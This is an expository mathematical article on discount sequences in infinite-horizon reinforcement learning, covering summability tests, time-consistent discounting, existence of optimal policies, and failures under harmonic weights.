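# Summability and Normalization of Discount Sequences in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning

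## Rewards, discount weights and values over an endless future

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent should act when a stream of numerical rewards is the only measure of its success. In many problems, this stream has no agreed end. Comparing ways of acting then requires turning each endless list of rewards into a single number. The usual method is discounting, which gives each future reward a weight and defines the value of a way of acting as the weighted sum. The weights determine whether that sum is finite and how far ahead the agent looks.

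### The agent and its environment

Time runs in steps 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. At step t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. Restricting rewards to this range loses little generality, because any bounded rewards can be linearly rescaled to fit it, as Hutter notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006).

The history before step t, written h_{<t}, is the record of actions, observations and rewards up to step t − 1. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. Given the history and the latest action, the environment specifies a probability distribution over the next observation and reward. The sets of actions and observations are finite.

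Most textbook work assumes a Markov decision process, the special case in which the latest observation and the current action are enough to determine those probabilities. The history-based setting drops that assumption. It suits theoretical "universal" agents such as AIXI, which initially considers every computable environment possible, gives simpler ones higher prior probability, and must work out from its history alone which one it faces. It also lets rewards depend on the past. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) give the example of a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes having the same dinner two nights in a row.

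### Why a plain sum cannot rank policies

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 0.9 at every step and another earns 0.1. After m steps their totals are 0.9m and 0.1m, so the first is clearly better. But both totals grow without bound as m increases, so both infinite sums are +∞, and a rule that picks the policy with the larger sum cannot choose between them. A policy that earns 1 on every millionth step and 0 otherwise also has an infinite sum, so the rule ranks it equal to the other two.

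Besides the fact that its total can be infinite, plain summing treats a reward as equally valuable whenever it arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object to this in *Time Consistent Discounting*, an earlier version of their work. Stopping the sum at a fixed lifetime m keeps the total finite but requires someone to know m. Hutter observes that often nobody does, because how long people let a system run tends to depend on how well it is doing.

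### Weights, tail sums and values

A discount sequence is a list of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, …, one for the reward at each step. Its tail sum from step t is

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …

The unnormalized value of a policy from step t, after history h_{<t}, is the expected weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

U_t = E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …]

The expectation is over everything the environment might return when the policy picks the actions. A discount sequence is summable if its total Γ_1 is finite. Because no reward exceeds 1, U_t is then at most Γ_t.

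A three-step example illustrates the definitions. The discount weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with zero afterwards, so Γ_1 = 1, Γ_2 = 0.5 and Γ_3 = 0.2. Policy A earns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Policy B earns 0 at step 1, either 1 or 0.6 with equal probability at step 2 (0.8 on average), and 0.9 at step 3.

- Policy A: U_1 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.45
- Policy B: U_1 = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

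Policy A has the higher value, although B's expected unweighted total reward is 1.7 against A's 1.0. From step 2 onward, B still has an unnormalized value of 0.42. Dividing this by Γ_2 = 0.5 gives B's normalized value, a weighted average reward of 0.84. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number rescales the values but preserves their order. With weights 1, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, A's value is 0.90 and B's is 0.84.

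### Calendar steps and delays

The definition above assigns each weight to a fixed step, so the reward at step 50 has weight γ_50 whether the agent is planning at step 1 or at step 49. A sliding discount assigns weights by delay instead, measured from the agent's current step. A reward due now has weight g_0, a reward one step away has weight g_1, and so on. The reward at step 50 therefore has weight g_49 when the agent plans at step 1 and g_1 when it plans at step 49.

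Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used the example of drinking champagne on the 26th of September to distinguish weighting by delay from weighting by calendar date. The drinker may weight that pleasure by how far off the date is, in which case the weight changes as the day approaches, or by the fact that it is his birthday, in which case the weight stays the same.

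The same weights can produce quite different behavior under the two schemes. For example, an agent with weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, … might have to choose at step 3 between an immediate reward of 0.5 and a reward of 1 at step 4. With calendar weights, the agent at step 1 compares 0.5 × 1/12 ≈ 0.042 with 1/20 = 0.05 and plans to wait. The weights are the same at step 3, so it does wait. With sliding weights, the agent starts with the same plan, because at step 1 the delays are 2 and 3 and the weights are again 1/12 and 1/20. But at step 3 the delays are 0 and 1 and the weights are 1/2 and 1/6, so the agent compares 0.25 with about 0.17 and takes the smaller reward, although it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people similarly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 once it is available today.

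### Which discounts keep an agent to its plans

Discounting is time-consistent if, in every environment, a plan that is optimal under the weights the agent uses now remains optimal under the weights it will use later. To say which discounts have this property, Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent a separate list of weights at every age. Write d^k_t for the weight that an agent at step k puts on the reward at step t. Their theorem is that the discounting is time-consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α_k > 0 with

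d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

In words, the weights at every age are a multiple of one fixed sequence. One direction holds because multiplying a list of weights by α_k cannot reorder policies, as in the three-step example. For the converse, suppose that the ratio of a later step's weight to an earlier step's weight differs between two ages. If the agent can choose either a reward r at the earlier step or a reward of 1 at the later one, with r strictly between the two ratios, it prefers one option at the first age and the other at the second. The sliding agent above reversed its preference in this way because its ratio was 0.6 at step 1 and 1/3 at step 3, and the reward on offer was 0.5.

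Strotz's older result follows from the theorem. Under a sliding discount, a reward with delay j seen from step 2 has delay j + 1 seen from step 1, so the theorem requires g_j = α_2 g_{j+1} for every j. Each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, so the weights are geometric, with g_j proportional to γ^j and γ = 1/α_2. (A constant list, γ = 1, also satisfies this condition, but its total is infinite.) Strotz had derived this in continuous time for a consumer spending down a fixed stock, and called it the "harmony case". Geometric discounting is both sliding and calendar-based because 0.95^(t−k) and 0.95^t differ only by the factor 0.95^(−k), which does not depend on t.

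Consistency requires geometric discounting only for sliding discounts. Any calendar sequence used unchanged at every age satisfies the theorem with α_k = 1, so consistency does not restrict the shape of the sequence. For example, an agent that uses the calendar sequence 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … grows more patient over time while remaining consistent. At step 1 the next reward counts for a third as much as the current one, and at step 100 for about 98% as much.

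Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment that gives a single reward, t/(t + 1), if the agent stops waiting at step t. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the current and the next reward, and none to anything later. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger, it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent with weights 0.95^t maximizes 0.95^t × t/(t + 1), so it stops at step 4 and receives 0.8.

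Small departures from consistency cause much smaller losses. Lattimore and Hutter also bound the loss, measured by the agent's weights at step 1, by the sum of the changes in its list of weights from each age to the next. For the agent that waits forever, this bound is as large as the total weight, so it guarantees nothing. For an agent that uses the calendar weights 1/(k(k+1)) but can compute only 100 steps ahead, the lists barely change and the bound is about 0.005, compared with a total weight of 1. Rounding errors in a consistent sequence are harmless for the same reason.

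### From Samuelson to universal agents

Economists trace discounted utility to a short 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted a unique numerical measure of utility rather than a theory of discounting, and modeled people spreading their income over time to obtain one. To do this, he assumed an exponential discount factor with a constant rate. He warned that his equations held only for someone who decides at the beginning of the period how to allocate income over the whole of it. Strotz later studied what happens when that person reconsiders.

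Hutter brought the calendar-step discount into the theory of universal agents in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, a paper on agents that do not know their environment. His first results there assumed a lifespan m chosen in advance. The current step can never pass a fixed m, so those results could not describe how a single policy performs in the long run. He replaced m with an arbitrary summable sequence γ_k, such as 1/k², and pointed out that the definition of the optimal policy then no longer depends on the step at which the agent plans. Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt had already analyzed general discount sequences in their 1985 book on bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks among a few options with unknown payoffs. Hutter's 2006 paper extended the analysis to arbitrary reward streams and compared a range of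 sequences.

### Five example sequences

Four of the sequences below come from that comparison. The fifth, the harmonic sequence, marks the point where things go wrong.

| Sequence | Weight γ_k | At k = 10 | At k = 1000 | Tail sum Γ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.95^k | 0.60 | 5 × 10^(−23) | 20 × 0.95^t |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.0091 | 0.0000010 | 1/t |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k), from k = 2 | 0.019 | 0.000021 | about 1/ln t |
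| Harmonic | 1/k | 0.1 | 0.001 | infinite |
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 1 if m ≥ 10 | 1 if m ≥ 1000 | m − t + 1 up to step m, then 0 |

The geometric sequence is the standard choice. One justification is mortality, since an agent that survives each step with probability 0.95 and cares about nothing after its death should weight a reward k steps ahead by 0.95^k. An agent with geometric discounting looks equally far ahead at every step. Hutter puts this distance at roughly 10 to 20 steps for a discount factor of 0.95.

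The quadratic sequence from the earlier examples has weights 1/(k(k+1)). Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighboring terms cancel and the tail sum from step t is exactly 1/t. Half of the weight remaining at step t therefore lies within the next t steps, and the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because people of age k seldom plan much more than k years ahead. The power sequences k^(−β), with β > 1, behave in much the same way.

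The weights in the near-harmonic sequence, 1/(k ln² k), shrink so slowly that at step t, half of the remaining weight lies more than roughly t² steps ahead, which is about 10,000 steps when t = 100. The formula is undefined at k = 1, where the logarithm is zero, so the sequence has to start at step 2 or take an arbitrary finite weight for step 1. Without the factor ln² k it becomes the harmonic sequence, 1/k, whose total is infinite. The harmonic sequence is easy to confuse with the hyperbolic discount that economists use to describe human impatience, 1/(1 + κd) for a delay of d steps. Neither is summable, but the harmonic sequence is time-consistent because its weights are fixed to calendar steps, while the hyperbolic delay is always measured from the current step.

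With a fixed lifetime m, the value is the undiscounted sum of rewards up to step m. This choice is time-consistent, but the designer has to know m in advance. After step m every policy has value zero, so questions about long-run behavior become meaningless, as Lattimore and Hutter remark.

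## Testing whether a discount sequence gives every policy a value

An agent that does not know its environment cannot tell which rewards it will receive, so its discount weights must give every possible reward stream a finite value. When the weights are non-negative, checking a single stream is enough.

### The test and its proof

The weighted sum γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + … converges for every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 exactly when the sum of the weights, Γ_1, is finite.

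Summability is necessary because the reward sequence 1, 1, 1, … is possible, and its weighted sum is Γ_1. It is sufficient because each term γ_k r_k lies between 0 and γ_k, so the running total never decreases and never exceeds Γ_1. Since Γ_1 is finite, the total converges.

The result carries over from reward sequences to policies. In a random environment, a policy can produce many reward sequences, but under summable weights each has a weighted sum between 0 and Γ_1, so the expected sum is also in this range. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step regardless of the agent's actions, every policy has value Γ_1, so no policy has a finite value if Γ_1 is infinite. Non-summable weights can still give finite values if the environments are restricted. For example, if the weight and reward at step k are both 1/k, the weighted sum is about 1.64.

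Whether a discount sequence has a finite sum depends only on its tail. Multiplying the first thousand weights by a million changes the total Γ_1 but cannot make a finite total infinite.

The proof also bounds the error from planning only n steps ahead, because rewards after step n contribute at most Γ_{n+1} to the value of any policy in any environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves the same bound for normalized values, where the error is at most the fraction of the remaining weight that the plan leaves out. With the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)), adding up only the first 999 expected rewards underestimates a policy's value by at most 0.001.

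### Why the rewards must be bounded

Summable weights do not guarantee a finite value if rewards can grow without limit. The weights 2^(−k) add up to 1, but if the reward at step k is 2^k, every term of the weighted sum equals 1 and the total is infinite. The same is true of any sequence of positive weights γ_k if the reward at step k is 1/γ_k.

The faster a sequence's weights shrink, the faster rewards can grow while the weighted sum still converges. With geometric weights 0.95^k, the sum converges if rewards grow by 5% per step, because 0.95 × 1.05 is just under 1, but diverges if they grow by 6%. With quadratic weights, the sum converges if rewards grow like √k but diverges if they grow like k, because it then becomes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the harmonic series without its first term. Leike adds that unbounded rewards can also make it unclear what an optimal action is.

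Rescaling bounded rewards to the range from 0 to 1 relies on summable weights. Replacing each reward r with cr + d, where c is positive, changes a policy's value from U_t to cU_t + dΓ_t. The extra term is finite and the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This argument would fail if Γ_t were infinite. Leike adds the condition that the environment's probabilities sum to 1. In an environment that might stop responding, adding a constant to every reward also gives the agent a reason to keep the environment going, which can change which policy is best.

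### Applying the test

The quadratic weights pass the test. Their tail sum is 1/t, so their total is exactly 1.

The harmonic weights 1/k fail the test, although they shrink to zero. The n weights from step n + 1 to step 2n are each at least 1/(2n), so each doubling of the number of steps adds at least 1/2 to the running total, which therefore grows without bound. The growth is very slow. The total is about 5.19 after 100 steps and 14.39 after a million, and it takes about 1.5 × 10^43 steps to reach 100.

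The integral test is the usual tool for other decreasing sequences. If γ_k = f(k) for a decreasing function f, the tail sum Γ_t lies between the integral of f from t to infinity and that integral plus γ_t. For the power weights k^(−β), the integral is t^(1−β)/(β − 1) if β > 1 and infinite otherwise, so the weights are summable only if β > 1.

The discount sequence t^(−β) is summable even when β is only slightly above 1, but most of its weight then lies very far in the future. With β = 1.1, the total is about 10.58 and the tail sum beyond t is about 10 × t^(−0.1), so t has to grow by a factor of 1,024 for the tail to halve.

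The near-harmonic weights 1/(k ln² k) are also summable, because the integral of 1/(x ln² x) from t to infinity is 1/ln t, which is finite. This tail shrinks so slowly that it falls below 0.01 only after about e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10^43 steps. The weights 1/(k ln k) are not summable, because the corresponding integral up to t grows like ln ln t.

The table shows how much of the total weight is still to come at different points. The near-harmonic sequence starts at step 2.

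| Weights | Total | Share left after step 100 | Share left after step 1,000,000 | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^k | 19 | 0.6% | practically 0 | 90 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 99 |
| k^(−1.1) | 10.58 | 60% | 24% | about 6 × 10^19 |
| 1/(k ln² k) | 2.11 | 10% | 3.4% | about 4 × 10^20 |

The near-harmonic shares look small at first because step 2 alone accounts for nearly half of the total. After that, the near-harmonic tail shrinks more slowly than the tail of any power sequence, and it eventually overtakes the tail of k^(−1.1). Leike also lists e^(−√k)/√k, which in the long run falls between the geometric and the power weights and has a tail sum of about 2e^(−√t).

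Computing partial sums cannot replace the proof. After a million steps, the partial sum of the convergent series Σ k^(−1.1) is about 8.07. The partial sum of the divergent series Σ 1/(k ln k) is only 3.42 by then, and takes more than 10^4000 steps to reach 10.

### The same threshold in continuous time

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive a matching condition for agents that act in continuous time. Their discount is a survival function, the probability that the task is still running at time t. If the task ends at a known constant rate λ, this probability is e^(−λt), the continuous form of geometric discounting. But the agent may be unsure of λ. If its beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with shape α and rate b, averaging over them gives the hyperbolic survival function

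S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^α.

The integral of S over all future time plays the role of Γ_1. It equals b/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and is infinite when α is 1 or less. In the investment problem that Schultheis and colleagues use as a test case, α = 3 and b = 1, so the total weight is 1/2. The standard hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + κt) has α = 1, the largest value for which the integral is infinite. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising its denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes it summable while keeping its behavior similar.

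The integral of a survival function is the expected lifetime of the task. For a known rate λ, this is 1/λ, which is finite. When α is at most 1, the agent gives so much probability to rates near zero that the average of 1/λ is infinite. Uncertainty about λ can therefore make the agent's discount non-summable, even though it would be summable if the agent knew λ.

Schultheis and colleagues state their theorem too broadly for α at or below 1. They claim that the value is infinite whenever rewards are bounded below, but a reward that is always 0 is bounded below and gives a value of 0. Their proof multiplies the infinite integral by the lowest possible reward, so it works only if that reward is positive. Their positive result assumes only that rewards are bounded above, which excludes a value of +∞ but not one of −∞. Neither problem affects their experiments, which use bounded rewards and α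 above 1.

### There is no slowest summable sequence

There is no heaviest sequence of discount weights that still passes the summability test, and therefore no most patient agent. Ash and Plaza (2020), in *No existe una serie convergente que sea la mayor* ("There is no largest convergent series"), give a short proof of this result, which they credit to the 19th-century mathematician Paul du Bois-Reymond.

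Take any summable sequence whose tail sums are all positive, and divide each weight by the square root of its tail sum:

δ_k = γ_k/√Γ_k.

Since Γ_k shrinks to zero, the ratio δ_k/γ_k = 1/√Γ_k grows without limit, so the new weights are eventually heavier by any factor one cares to name. To see that they are still summable, write γ_k as Γ_k − Γ_{k+1} and factor it as a difference of squares:

γ_k = (√Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1})(√Γ_k + √Γ_{k+1}) ≤ 2√Γ_k (√Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1}).

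Dividing by √Γ_k gives

δ_k ≤ 2(√Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1}).

When we add these bounds, neighboring terms cancel and the total is at most 2√Γ_1. Ash and Plaza present the same argument as a picture, with the new weights as rectangles under the curve 1/√x between 0 and Γ_1.

For the quadratic weights, Γ_k = 1/k, so the new weights are 1/(√k (k + 1)). They shrink roughly like k^(−1.5) and sum to about 1.86, below the bound of 2. Repeating the step gives weights that shrink like k^(−1.25), then k^(−1.125), and so on, with the exponent approaching −1 but never reaching it. A single step turns geometric weights with factor 0.95 into geometric weights with factor √0.95 ≈ 0.975, and turns the near-harmonic weights into roughly 1/(k ln^1.5 k).

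The new agent is also more patient at every step. Because 1/√Γ_k increases with k, the change increases the weight on later rewards relative to earlier ones, so a larger fraction of the remaining weight lies beyond any given delay.

Dividing each weight by the whole tail sum instead of its square root gives the step shares γ_k/Γ_k, whose total is always infinite. From any step m, the shares up to step n add up to at least (Γ_m − Γ_{n+1})/Γ_m, because each denominator is at most Γ_m. This bound exceeds 1/2 once n is large enough, and the same argument then applies starting from n + 1. For the quadratic weights, the step shares are 1/(k + 1), which are the harmonic weights shifted by one step.

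No divergent series grows most slowly, so comparison with a single reference sequence cannot decide every case. For example, comparison with power weights fails for both 1/(k ln k) and 1/(k ln² k), because for large k they are larger than every summable power sequence but smaller than 1/k.

### Why an optimal policy exists

Even if every policy has a finite value, there might be no best policy. The values could approach a least upper bound that no policy reaches, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … approach 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists in every environment if the sets of actions and observations are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are summable.

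The proof treats policies as points in a space, where two policies are closer the longer they agree. If T is the first step at which they choose different actions after some history, the distance between them is e^(−T).

This space is compact, which means that every infinite list of policies has a sublist that converges to some policy. This holds because there are only finitely many ways to act during the first n steps. For example, with two actions and two possible percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward, the agent needs an action for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories during the first three steps, so it can act in 2^21, or about 2.1 million, different ways. In an infinite list of policies, infinitely many must therefore agree on step 1, infinitely many of those must also agree on step 2, and so on. Copying the agreed actions at each step defines a limit policy, and picking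 one policy from each successive group gives a sublist that converges to it. Lattimore and Hutter reach the same conclusion by showing that the space is complete and that finitely many balls of any given radius cover it.

Summability then makes the value continuous, meaning that policies that agree for many steps have similar values. If two policies agree through step n, their first n rewards have the same probabilities. Later rewards contribute between 0 and Γ_{n+1} to each policy's value, so the two values differ by at most Γ_{n+1}, which goes to zero as n grows. With quadratic weights, the values of two policies that agree for 99 steps differ by at most 0.01. With near-harmonic weights, the values can differ by about 0.07 even when the policies agree for a million steps, but this bound also goes to zero.

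The extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, completes the proof. If a sequence of policies has values approaching the least upper bound, some subsequence converges to a policy π. By continuity, the values along the subsequence converge to the value of π, so the value of π equals the least upper bound.

This policy is best from step 1. Leike defines optimality more strictly, requiring a policy to be best after every history, including those it would never produce. Applying the theorem from each history gives a best next action there, and a policy that always takes such an action meets this stricter definition. Following it for n steps and then switching to an optimal continuation loses nothing, so never switching loses at most Γ_{n+1}. This holds for every n, and Γ_{n+1} tends to 0, so the loss is zero.

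Policies that choose actions at random cannot do better than the best deterministic policy, because their values are averages of the values of deterministic policies. The theorem also covers environments that contain other agents. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), which studies agents that learn to predict one another, uses the theorem to establish that optimal deterministic policies exist.

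Compactness also helps when an agent's weights change inconsistently with age, so no single policy is best at every age. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player who chooses only that step's action. They prove that under some policy, no player can do better by changing only its own action. The proof finds such a policy for each environment that gives no reward after a fixed step, then takes a limit as that step goes to infinity. The agent from their waiting example, which cares only about the current and next rewards, has two such policies, both better than waiting forever, which earns nothing. One stops at any odd step and so collects 1/2 at step 1, while the other stops at any even step and collects 2/3 at step 2.

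### What each assumption contributes

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. Suppose an agent can pull any of infinitely many levers, and lever n always gives a reward of 1 − 1/n. Every lever is worse than the next, so no policy is optimal, although lever 100 comes within 1% of the upper bound. Lattimore and Hutter expect that some of their results would still hold in such cases for ε-optimal policies, with a small added error. Leike suggests that compact sets of actions and percepts might replace finite ones.

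The counting step requires finitely many observations, but if there are finitely many actions, the conclusion also holds for a countably infinite set of observations. The agent can still pick the best action after each history, and the Γ_{n+1} argument shows that the resulting policy is optimal. The counting step also needs a similar restriction on rewards. Leike assumes finitely many percepts, while Lattimore and Hutter allow any reward between 0 and 1 but require the history and the latest action to determine it.

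If rewards are bounded, what happens after step n can change the value by at most Γ_{n+1}. If rewards could grow without limit, two policies that agree for a thousand steps could still have very different values. Leike also assumes that the discount sequence is computable, but only to study whether a program could calculate or approximate the optimal policy. The existence of that policy does not depend on this assumption.

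Summability makes Γ_{n+1} shrink to zero, and without it the value can be discontinuous in the policy. For example, suppose an agent leaves a room with probability p at each step and receives a single reward of 1 when it leaves. If every weight is 1, the value is 1 for every positive p but drops to 0 at p = 0. With weights 0.95^k, the value is 0.95p/(0.05 + 0.95p), which is about 0.16 for p = 0.01 and 0.02 for p = 0.001, and falls smoothly to 0. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) examines such jumps in Markov decision processes, measuring the closeness of policies by their action probabilities. The jumps occur only at policies that give some action probability zero, and when rewards are non-negative they never occur at an optimal policy.

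Lattimore and Hutter's theorem assumes that the expected value remaining after step t shrinks to zero as t grows, at a rate that holds for all policies at once. This condition is weaker than summability, and summable weights guarantee it in every environment. With non-summable weights, Γ_{n+1} is infinite for every n, so whether the condition holds depends on the environment, and in some environments no policy is optimal.

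## What fails when the weights are not summable

The harmonic weights 1/k only just fail the summability test, but in some environments an agent that uses them cannot rank policies by value, or has no policy that is close to optimal.

### Policies that tie at infinity

If a policy's reward never falls below some positive number c, its value under harmonic weights is at least c times the sum of the weights, which is infinite. A policy that earns 0.9 at every step therefore ties with one that earns 0.1 at +∞, as it does without discounting. The tie holds even though their weighted totals after a million steps are 12.95 and 1.44, and the gap keeps widening.

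With weights 1/t, a policy can have infinite value even if its rewards become rare. The reciprocals of the prime numbers have an infinite sum, so a policy that earns 1 only on prime-numbered steps ties at infinite value with one that earns 1 on every step, although their running totals after a million steps are about 2.89 and 14.39. Only very sparse rewards give a finite value. For example, a policy that earns 1 only on perfect-square steps has a value of about 1.64.

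The tie also means that delaying reward doesn't lower a policy's value. A policy that does nothing for a billion steps and then earns 1 per step forever gives up about 21.3 units of weighted reward, but its value is still infinite, and waiting another billion steps doesn't change that. All these policies are optimal because no value exceeds +∞, so an agent that relies on their values never has a reason to start earning reward.

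### Running differences that never settle

One response is to compare running totals instead of final values. The policy that earns 0.9 is ahead of the one that earns 0.1 at every step, so it should rank higher. The overtaking criterion, which *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) examines for undiscounted rewards, is based on this idea. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if the lower limit of A's running total minus B's is zero or more, so A may repeatedly fall behind B, but only by amounts that shrink to zero.

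The criterion leaves some pairs of policies unranked. For example, with weights 1/t, the steps can be split into blocks that double in length: 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, and so on. Policy A earns 1 on each step in the odd-numbered blocks, and policy B does so in the even-numbered blocks. The weights in successive blocks add up to 1, 0.833, 0.760, 0.725 and 0.709, and these sums approach ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the integral of 1/x from n to 2n. A's weighted total minus B's therefore keeps rising and falling by about ln 2. It never converges, and in the long run it swings between about 0.21 and 0.90.

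A always leads here, by at least 1/6 (after step 3), so the overtaking criterion still ranks A higher, although no single number measures how much better A is. But if B receives an extra reward of 1/2 at step 1, A's lead swings between about −0.29 and 0.40 in the long run. The leader then changes in every block, and neither policy is at least as good as the other by that criterion. With quadratic weights, the blocks weigh 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so A is still better, worth 2/3 compared with 7/12 for B with its bonus.

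Such pairs exist for every non-summable sequence. After any number of steps, the remaining weights still have an infinite sum, so we can give A enough consecutive rewards to lead by 1, then give B enough to lead by 1, and repeat this forever.

Averaging the rewards does not help with these policies either. Hutter uses A's reward stream as an example where the unweighted average of the first m rewards keeps oscillating between about 1/3 and 2/3 as m grows.

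Undecided pairs of policies also occur in very small environments. Jonsson describes a deterministic Markov decision process with three states where the first action determines whether the agent receives rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … or c, 2, 0, 2, …, with c between 0 and 2. Without discounting, the running difference in total reward alternates between 2 − c and −c, so no policy is optimal under the overtaking criterion. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter makes a similar objection to the differential gain, another measure for comparing policies with infinite total rewards. He notes that the differential gain may oscillate in general environments and calls this "the old convergence problem in slightly different form".

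### Rewards that can no longer be shifted

If rewards can be negative, a weighted sum may converge because its terms cancel. Under harmonic weights, a policy that earns +1, −1, +1, −1, … has value 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2. Adding 1 to each reward and halving the result rescales the rewards to [0, 1], but the stream becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose weighted sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … is infinite.

The rescaling erases a ranking of policies. Before rescaling, the alternating policy is worth 0.693, a policy that always earns 0 is worth 0, and a policy that earns −1, +1, −1, +1, … is worth −0.693. Afterwards, all three are worth +∞. Under quadratic weights, the same rescaling halves each value and adds Γ_1/2 = 0.5, so the values change from 0.386, 0 and −0.386 to 0.693, 0.5 and 0.307 and keep their order.

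If a series converges only because its positive and negative terms cancel, its sum depends on the order of the terms. For example, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.693, but taking two positive terms for each negative one gives 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 1.04. For a single reward stream, the natural order is time. In a random environment, however, one can either total each possible stream and then average the totals, or average the reward at each step and then sum the averages. Without summable weights, the two results may differ.

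Comparing running totals avoids the problem with shifts, because a constant added to both policies' rewards cancels in the difference. Jonsson makes this invariance one of his axioms, and the overtaking criterion satisfies it. The criterion also breaks the simplest ties, but it leaves some pairs of policies unranked.

### An environment with no best policy

Suppose that at each step an agent can wait or stop, and that waiting pays nothing. If it stops at step k, it receives 1 on each of the steps from k + 1 to k² and nothing after that. Seen from the start, stopping at step k is worth

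1/(k+1) + 1/(k+2) + … + 1/k²,

which is close to ln k² − ln k = ln k.

| Stop at step k | Steps that pay 1 | Value under 1/k | Value under 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 4–9 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 11–100 | 2.26 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 101–10,000 | 4.60 | 0.0098 |
| 1000 | 1001–1,000,000 | 6.91 | 0.0010 |
| Never | none | 0 | 0 |

Under harmonic weights, every value is finite, but the values have no upper bound. An ε-optimal policy would have to come within ε of their supremum, which is +∞, so none exists for any ε. At step k, waiting one more step gives up a reward with weight 1/(k+1) and adds 2k + 1 later rewards worth about 2/k in total. The net gain is about 1/k, so waiting always looks better, and an agent that acts on this comparison waits forever and gets nothing, even though it is time-consistent.

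Under quadratic weights, the best choice is to stop at step 3, which is worth 0.15. There is also a best choice under the near-harmonic weights 1/(k ln² k), which is to stop at step 2 for a value of about 0.41. Under any summable weights, stopping at step k is worth at most Γ_{k+1}, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so only finitely many stopping times are candidates for the best choice.

Choosing the stopping time at random doesn't solve the harmonic agent's problem. If it stops at step k with probability proportional to 1/(k ln² k) for k ≥ 2, its expected value behaves like the sum of 1/(k ln k) and is infinite, even though the agent is certain to stop at some finite step and collect a finite amount. Postponing every stop by a million steps also gives an infinite expected value, so the two policies tie.

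Hutter gives two undiscounted examples of agents that wait forever. In one, the agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k when it first switches to a different action at step k. Switching later always earns a larger reward, but the upper bound is 1 and switching at step 100 comes within 0.01 of it, so ε-optimal policies exist. Harmonic weights cause no trouble in this environment, because switching at step k is then worth (k − 1)/k², which is largest at k = 2. Long waits lose value because the weight shrinks to zero while the single reward stays bounded. Harmonic weights fail in the stopping environment because the number of rewards grows with the wait.

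Hutter's other example, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has rewards that grow in this way. An agent that works for √l days in a row earns l days of holiday. If it knows that it will live for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer the lifetime, the later it should stop working, and in the limit it works forever for no reward. But this agent can earn holidays repeatedly. If it keeps working for two days and then resting for four, it is rewarded on two thirds of all days, and its undiscounted total is infinite. The failure in this example comes from taking the limit of the best plans for finite lifetimes. In the stopping environment, the agent can stop only once, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating a short cycle.

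### Lattimore and Hutter's corrected assumption

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem uses another condition in place of summability, and they changed that condition between two versions of their work. The stopping environment explains the change. T_π(t) denotes the expected weighted reward that policy π collects from step t onward, as seen from the start. The two versions state the condition as follows.

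- In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter required T_π(t) to approach 0 for each policy π separately.
- In the journal version, Lattimore and Hutter required the least upper bound of T_π(t) over all policies to approach 0.

The stopping environment satisfies the 2011 condition. A policy that stops at step k collects nothing after step k², and a policy that never stops collects nothing, so each policy's remaining reward reaches zero. The environment violates the journal condition because at any step t some policies have not stopped, and the total rewards they will collect have no upper bound. It also meets the other requirements, with two actions, a single observation and rewards between 0 and 1 that the history determines. The 2011 theorem therefore implies that the environment has an optimal policy, but it has none.

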